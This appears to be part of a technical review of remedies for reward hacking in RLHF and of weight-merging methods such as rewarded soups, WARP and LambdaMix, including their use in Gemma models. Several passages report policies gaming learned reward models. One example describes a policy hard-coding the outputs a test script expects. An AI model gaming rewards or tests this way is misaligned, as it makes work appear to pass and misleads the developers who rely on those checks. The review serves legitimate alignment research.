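| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Those that differ between runs | Training several reward models |
| Prediction ensemble | Those that differ between runs or pretrainings | Running several reward models |
| KL penalty | Any that appear far from the starting policy | Less room for improvement |
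| Fresh preference data | Those on the policy's new kinds of answers | Repeated labelling |
| Removing a known bias | One identified bias, even if shared | Finding the bias and building examples of it |
| Causal reward modeling | Reliance on features unrelated to the prompt | An extra network and its training data |
| Checkable rewards | Those of a learned reward model | Limited to tasks a program can check |

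A KL penalty is the least targeted of these remedies because it limits how far the policy can go to exploit the reward model's errors, shared or not, without correcting them. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that it works best alongside a better reward model, which allows a much weaker penalty. *WARP* also changes the reference model used to calculate the penalty.

Removing a known bias is cheap when it works. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues took the reward model's internal features for wordy correct answers, averaged them, and subtracted the average for concise correct answers. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. For each new answer with features h, they replaced h with

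h − (p · h) p

before the final layer computed the score. This removes whatever part of h lies along p. When they used the corrected models to choose among 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method reduced the bias against uncertainty but failed on flattery. It could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without making something else worse, such as agreement with right ones. The developer must also know about the bias beforehand. Fein and colleagues compared the method with an earlier length correction but not with WARM. Since a merged reward model is an ordinary network, a developer could apply this method to one.

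Causal reward modeling tries to work without a list of known biases. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone. This is easy when the answer does what the prompt asked, while padding and flattery help little. They used 20,000 prompts with four answers each, mostly from different language models, so that style varied while the purpose stayed the same. Training took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. They used the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model, and accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

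That gain was measured against an ordinary reward model, so it does not show how the method compares with averaging. The method can misjudge refusals of harmful requests, which can look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra signal when it conflicts too strongly with the preference label. It may also be less effective against the kind of flattery that Fein and colleagues measured, because it assumes that unwanted features are not closely tied to the prompt, whereas an answer that repeats the user's mistaken suggestion is closely tied to it.

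Miao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between WARM and a remedy of this general type. Their own method, InfoRM, performed much better. But InfoRM keeps any feature that predicts the raters' choices, so a preference for length could survive.

Checkable rewards avoid the need for a learned reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with a set of tests, a script can check whether the policy succeeded. A policy can still exploit a badly written script, for example by hard-coding the outputs that a test expects, but it cannot earn a higher reward through confident or flattering prose. Checkable rewards are therefore the strongest remedy where they apply, but they do not cover most of what WARM was designed for, such as judging which of two summaries reads better.

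### Fresh data and "teacher hacking"

For such tasks, fresh preference data is the most direct remedy for errors like the overuse of lists. Once half of a policy's answers are lists, raters see many of them and can mark down the bad ones. But collecting this data is expensive, and it can't correct a preference that the raters themselves hold.

Ramé has since co-written a paper on a related problem, for which new data turned out to be the main remedy. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), including Ramé, investigated whether the student might learn the teacher's flaws instead of the behaviour the teacher was meant to pass on. They treated a 3-billion-parameter model as the truth, trained a smaller teacher on its answers, and trained a student on the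 teacher. They could then measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the original model.

When the student made 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept moving closer to the teacher but, after a while, further from the truth. This problem, called teacher hacking, did not occur when the teacher or the student generated new answers for each pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Using a fifth of the prompts with five answers to each, which kept the total number of answers the same, made it worse. The remedy Ramé named in a post about the paper was diversity and online data, meaning answers generated during training, and did not include merging.

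The lesson applies only partly to reward hacking. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly ends up no worse than the teacher, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever answers score highest, even if they are strange. WARM's policies still hacked the reward even though they were already training on new answers they had generated themselves.

Online data is not always enough in distillation either. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied student models that write their own answers to mathematics problems while a teacher model assesses each word or word fragment. During training, the share of answers stuck in repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Once a phrase has appeared many times, the teacher also gives another repetition a high probability, so the student can match the teacher by repeating itself. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference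 between the two models by a factor of 63. Training only on the 20% of positions where the two models differed most raised accuracy from about 7% to 15%. The full method reached about 20% by also limiting the size of each correction and directly training the student on words that the teacher rates as likely but the student rarely writes.

WARM's reinforcement learning and Yu and colleagues' distillation both used new text, but the model judging it stayed the same. Fresh preference data also updates the reward model, which learns from people's labels on the new answers.

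## Averaging the language models themselves

Ramé and colleagues also average policies, the language models that RLHF trains. Rewarded soups (June 2023) is meant to let people with different values adjust one system, and WARP (June 2024) is meant to increase reward without moving the model as far from its starting point.

### Rewarded soups

People disagree about what makes a good answer. For example, some readers want a summary to cover everything, while others would give up coverage for strict faithfulness to the source. A developer can build a reward model for each quality, but normally has to choose their weights in advance, say 70% coverage and 30% faithfulness, and then train one policy on the combination. That policy won't match the preferences of a user who wants the opposite weighting.

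The standard alternative, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains a new policy for every mix of rewards. In steps of 10%, two rewards require 11 policies, three require 66 and four require 286. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train only one policy per reward, all from the same starting weights, and then interpolate:

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N,

where the coefficients λ are zero or more and sum to 1. Nobody has to choose them until training is over. A user who knows the balance they want can use it directly as the coefficients. Otherwise the developer tries several settings on sample prompts and keeps the one the user likes best. Either way, the result is a single network.

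The team tested this on LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, training one policy for completeness and one for faithfulness. They compared the soups made from these two training runs with policies trained separately on different mixes, which took more runs. The measure was hypervolume, here the area between a method's set of solutions and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, the soups scored 0.367, about 8% worse than the separately trained policies' 0.340. On Reddit summaries, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Both methods scored 0.140 in an image-captioning test. The soups still worked when the team doubled the length of training in two tasks.

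These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so they would not reveal any reward hacking. The team checked that summaries from the interpolated policies were about as fluent as those from the original policies, which rules out garbled text but not subtler faults.

Soups performed best relative to separate training when the rewards were similar, such as two measures of how attractive an image is. They did worse when the team added a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that fully opposed rewards would probably give worse results, because the policies end up further apart. This is a problem for a method meant to handle disagreement, since the choice of values matters most where they conflict.

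### What the theory guarantees

The team proves that soups are optimal, or close to it, when each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. In the simplest version, reward i is highest at the weights θᵢ and falls off equally in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

For a user who gives reward i the weight μᵢ, the best policy is then a soup with coefficients proportional to μᵢηᵢ. If a user cares equally about two rewards but the first falls off three times as fast, the best soup is 75% of the first policy and 25% of the second. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that two values count equally. In the captioning test, however, using the user's preferences as coefficients came close to the best result.

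A more realistic version lets each reward respond differently to each parameter. The ideal policy would then need a different coefficient for every parameter, but a soup has only one per policy. For two rewards, suppose each policy beats the other by Δ on its own reward. The soup's loss compared with the ideal policy is at most

μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] × Δ,

where μ is the user's weight on the second reward and M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to any one parameter. With equal preferences and M = 2, the soup loses at most 3% of Δ. With M = 10, it could lose 17%. The quadratic assumption is reasonable only while the policies stay close together.

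The guarantee also covers only users whose preferences can be written as a weighted sum of the given rewards. This excludes someone who wants the fullest summary available but will not accept a single false statement, because no amount of coverage makes up for an error. Ramé and colleagues concede this limit, but they found that soups improved on the models they were averaged from for some captioning measures that no weighted sum of the training rewards could express.

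### The pluralism claim

The team makes a political case for soups as well as a technical one. In their NeurIPS slides on *Rewarded soups*, they note that raters agree only about 65% of the time, and give disagreement between Democrats and Republicans as an example. They list transparency and fairness among the benefits, including "less ideological hegemony" and better service for under-represented groups, and suggest that an outside committee without technical training could help regulate the system. The paper objects that in ordinary RLHF, engineers settle the trade-offs before training, based on ratings from a small and unrepresentative group of workers.

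Postponing the choice helps because a committee can compare the answers of 11 soups much more easily than it can predict the effect of a reward formula. But someone still has to choose the rewards and set the coefficients. If the company does both, users gain little influence. If each user sets the coefficients, the team warns that the system may reinforce people's existing biases and worsen polarization. They favour personalization within limits, possibly set by training the ingredient policies on carefully inspected rewards. Whoever inspects those rewards then holds much of the power that soups were meant to spread.

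A soup also cannot recover a value that none of its rewards measures. If one policy was trained for completeness and another for faithfulness, no coefficient controls plain language, so a reader with limited English cannot ask for more of it. The team proposes to keep adding policies trained on new rewards, which is easy because the existing ones need no retraining. But each new reward requires preference data, and developers are likely to have the least of it from under-represented groups.

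The experiments do not test the fairness claim. They trade off qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. The reward models for the chatbot tasks all judge whether an answer is adequate and differ mainly in architecture and training. No reward model represents the values of a particular group. The evidence suggests that soups can adjust a trade-off with little compute, but whether this would make AI fairer depends on who controls the adjustment.

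### The formal case against merging

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, argue that merging weights is the wrong way to combine policies. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for reward Rᵢ gives an answer y the probability

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Rᵢ(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model. Now raise each policy to a power wᵢ, with the powers summing to 1, and multiply them together. The exponents add up:

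π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)/β).

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted mix of rewards. Combining the policies' probabilities therefore produces this policy, but there may be no average of their model weights that does. Shi and colleagues show that the best policy can be one that interpolating the weights cannot reach, under KL divergence and most related penalties. This doesn't contradict the proof for soups, which assumes that rewards are quadratic in the model weights, but it shows how much the proof's conclusion depends on that assumption.

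Their own method, multi-objective decoding, runs every policy to choose each word and combines their probabilities. Suppose only two words are possible, and one policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.38. Working word by word only approximates the formula, which applies to whole answers.

The method beat rewarded soups in most of their comparisons. When they gave helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equal weight, it earned 12.8% more reward overall. Unlike soups, it can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they split text into the same units. But it is a prediction ensemble, so combining three policies requires running three networks for every user. Ramé's team had found the same trade-off in captioning, where combining predictions beat the soup but took twice as much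 computation to run.

### Training one policy for every preference

A third option is to train a single policy that takes the user's preferences as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes the advantage of covering every mix of preferences with one training run, instead of doing one run per preference.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, compared such policies with merging. Their method, LambdaMix, still averages weights, but it trains them to be averaged. It freezes a language model and adds one adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each reward. At each step it draws a preference, say 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness, mixes the adapters in that proportion, and generates answers with the mixed model. It then weights the rewards in the same proportions and updates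 the adapters. In a rewarded soup, by contrast, each policy trains separately, and nobody tests the mixtures until training ends.

They tested LambdaMix on four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, using one task on helpfulness and harmlessness and another on solving mathematics problems while following instructions. LambdaMix covered more of the possible trade-offs than every other merging method they tested, including plain interpolation as in rewarded soups. On the two largest models, every competing policy in the helpfulness and harmlessness task did worse on both scores than at least one LambdaMix setting.

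Policies that read the preference as text in the prompt responded much less to it. On the 9-billion-parameter model, changing the preference moved the helpfulness score by 1.93 points with LambdaMix and by 0.30 with a text prompt. Mixing weights therefore still looks like a good way to control a policy, but training the parts separately seems to limit how well it works. The main remaining advantage of ordinary soups is that developers can add a new reward later or combine policies they did not train together.

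Some strong recent evidence also supports soups. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs. Loose rewards tested programs only on small inputs, so a correct but slow program could pass, while strict rewards included large inputs. Interpolating between a policy trained on a loose reward and one trained on a strict reward reproduced the behaviour of policies trained on rewards of intermediate strictness. As the interpolation moved towards the strict policy, the share of problems solved stayed nearly constant, but fewer programs failed because they were too slow and more failed because they were wrong.

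They could also extrapolate past the strict policy, along the line from the loose one. This suppressed slow programs further than any of their training runs had. On 141 problems that both policies solved, an extrapolated policy's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict policy's. But extrapolation also produced more wrong answers, and at extreme settings the output broke down. The method addresses one known form of reward hacking, since the developer must first train a policy that does more of it. Zheng and colleagues also stress that the two policies should share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect, but human values rarely differ in only one respect.

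### WARP

In *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) train all the policies on the same reward and no longer aim to serve different preferences. They merge weights at three stages to address the tension between earning reward and staying close to the starting model, which preserves the policy's general abilities.

The first stage changes the KL penalty. During training the policy earns

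r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) ),

and the anchor is normally the starting model. In WARP the anchor is a moving average of the policy's own weights. After each training step,

θ_anchor ← 0.99 θ_anchor + 0.01 θ_policy.

The anchor follows the policy with a delay, and the influence of any past state halves about every 69 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it goes. With a fixed anchor and the same penalty strength, the reward levelled off early. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps.

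In the second stage, the team merges policies from separate runs that saw the prompts in different orders. They average the changes each run made to the starting weights, using a method called spherical interpolation. For two changes δ₁ and δ₂ at an angle Ω,

merged change = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] δ₂.

The changes were almost perpendicular. The plain average of two perpendicular changes of length 1 has a length of 0.71, so the merged policy ends up closer to the starting point. Spherical interpolation with λ = 0.5 multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the result keeps a length of 1. This method produced a higher reward than plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

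The third stage deliberately moves partway back to the start:

θ_new = (1 − η) θ_start + η θ_merged.

With η = 0.3, the new policy keeps 30% of the merged change. This gives up some reward but reduces the KL divergence proportionally more. The new policy then becomes the starting point for another round.

### WARP's results and their cost

The team applied WARP to Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. Each round produced a better combination of reward and KL divergence than the last, with smaller gains in later rounds. But the paper's main plot uses scores from the same reward model that trained the policies, so the plot alone cannot rule out reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues say that this reward model matches human preferences well only near the starting policy. It was the largest one available, so unlike in their WARM experiments, they had no larger reward model to use as a control.

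They therefore also compared answers side by side with answers from models by Mistral, a French AI company. An answer scores 0.5 if judged slightly better, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better, with negative scores for losses.

| Policy | Score against Mistral 7B v2 | Score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with the moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
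| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone did no better than the existing release, so the gain came from merging and repetition, and it stopped after the third round. The three-round policy beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks, with accuracy rising from 55.6% to 66.8% on school mathematics problems and from 56.4% to 57.6% on a broad test of knowledge. These results are good evidence that the higher reward did not come entirely from reward hacking. They are weaker evidence for merging, because the policy was compared with a finished release, not with a single run on the same reward model.

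WARP also used about five times as many training steps as the single run in the table. Its three rounds took two runs of 9,000 steps and four of 7,000, or 46,000 steps in total. Neither the side-by-side scores nor the benchmark results include an ordinary run given that much training. The team says WARP takes a lot of computation to train but considers this "a feature rather than a bug", because it lets developers use extra computation to get a better policy.

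Ramé's argument that averaging is cheap therefore applies to running a model, and whether training is cheap depends on the alternative.

| Method | Training | Networks running for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | One run | One |
| A separate policy for each mix | One run per mix | One |
| Rewarded soup | One run per reward | One |
| Multi-objective decoding | One run per reward | One per reward |
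| LambdaMix | One run for all mixes | One |
| WARP | Several runs per round, over several rounds | One |

Training a rewarded soup takes much less compute than training a separate policy for each mix of rewards, but more than LambdaMix. WARP takes more compute than ordinary RLHF from the start. For a model with millions of users, a fivefold increase in compute for this last phase of training may be worthwhile because it happens only once, while an ensemble uses extra compute for every answer.

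### Adoption in released models

Google has used the methods in its open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes averaging the models from each phase of fine-tuning, as well as models from runs with different hyperparameters, and cites work by Ramé and colleagues for the latter. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) provides the clearest case, listing improved versions of WARM and WARP as part of the reinforcement-learning phase. The developers combined averaged reward models trained on human feedback with checkable rewards for mathematics and code.

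Gemma 3 was much better than Gemma 2, but merging was one of many changes. The two reports include experiments on individual design choices, such as distillation and architecture, but these don't show how much merging contributed.

The latest Gemma report, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), describes the fine-tuning as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added ability to reason before answering. It lists Ramé as a core contributor but names no merging method and cites none of his papers. Google probably still uses some form of merging, but the report does not confirm it.

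Google adopted averaging to improve a single model for everyone. None of the three reports describes a rewarded soup whose balance users can set, which is the pluralist use Ramé's team proposed in 2023.

Distillation is an alternative to merging for combining specialists, since one student model can learn from several expert teachers. The teachers need not share a starting point or an architecture, but the student needs a further training run. Google has used both methods together, and the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports describe merging alongside distillation from a larger general-purpose teacher. Cohere and Meta have also used merging, but these examples do not establish whether most developers now prefer to merge specialists or distil them.
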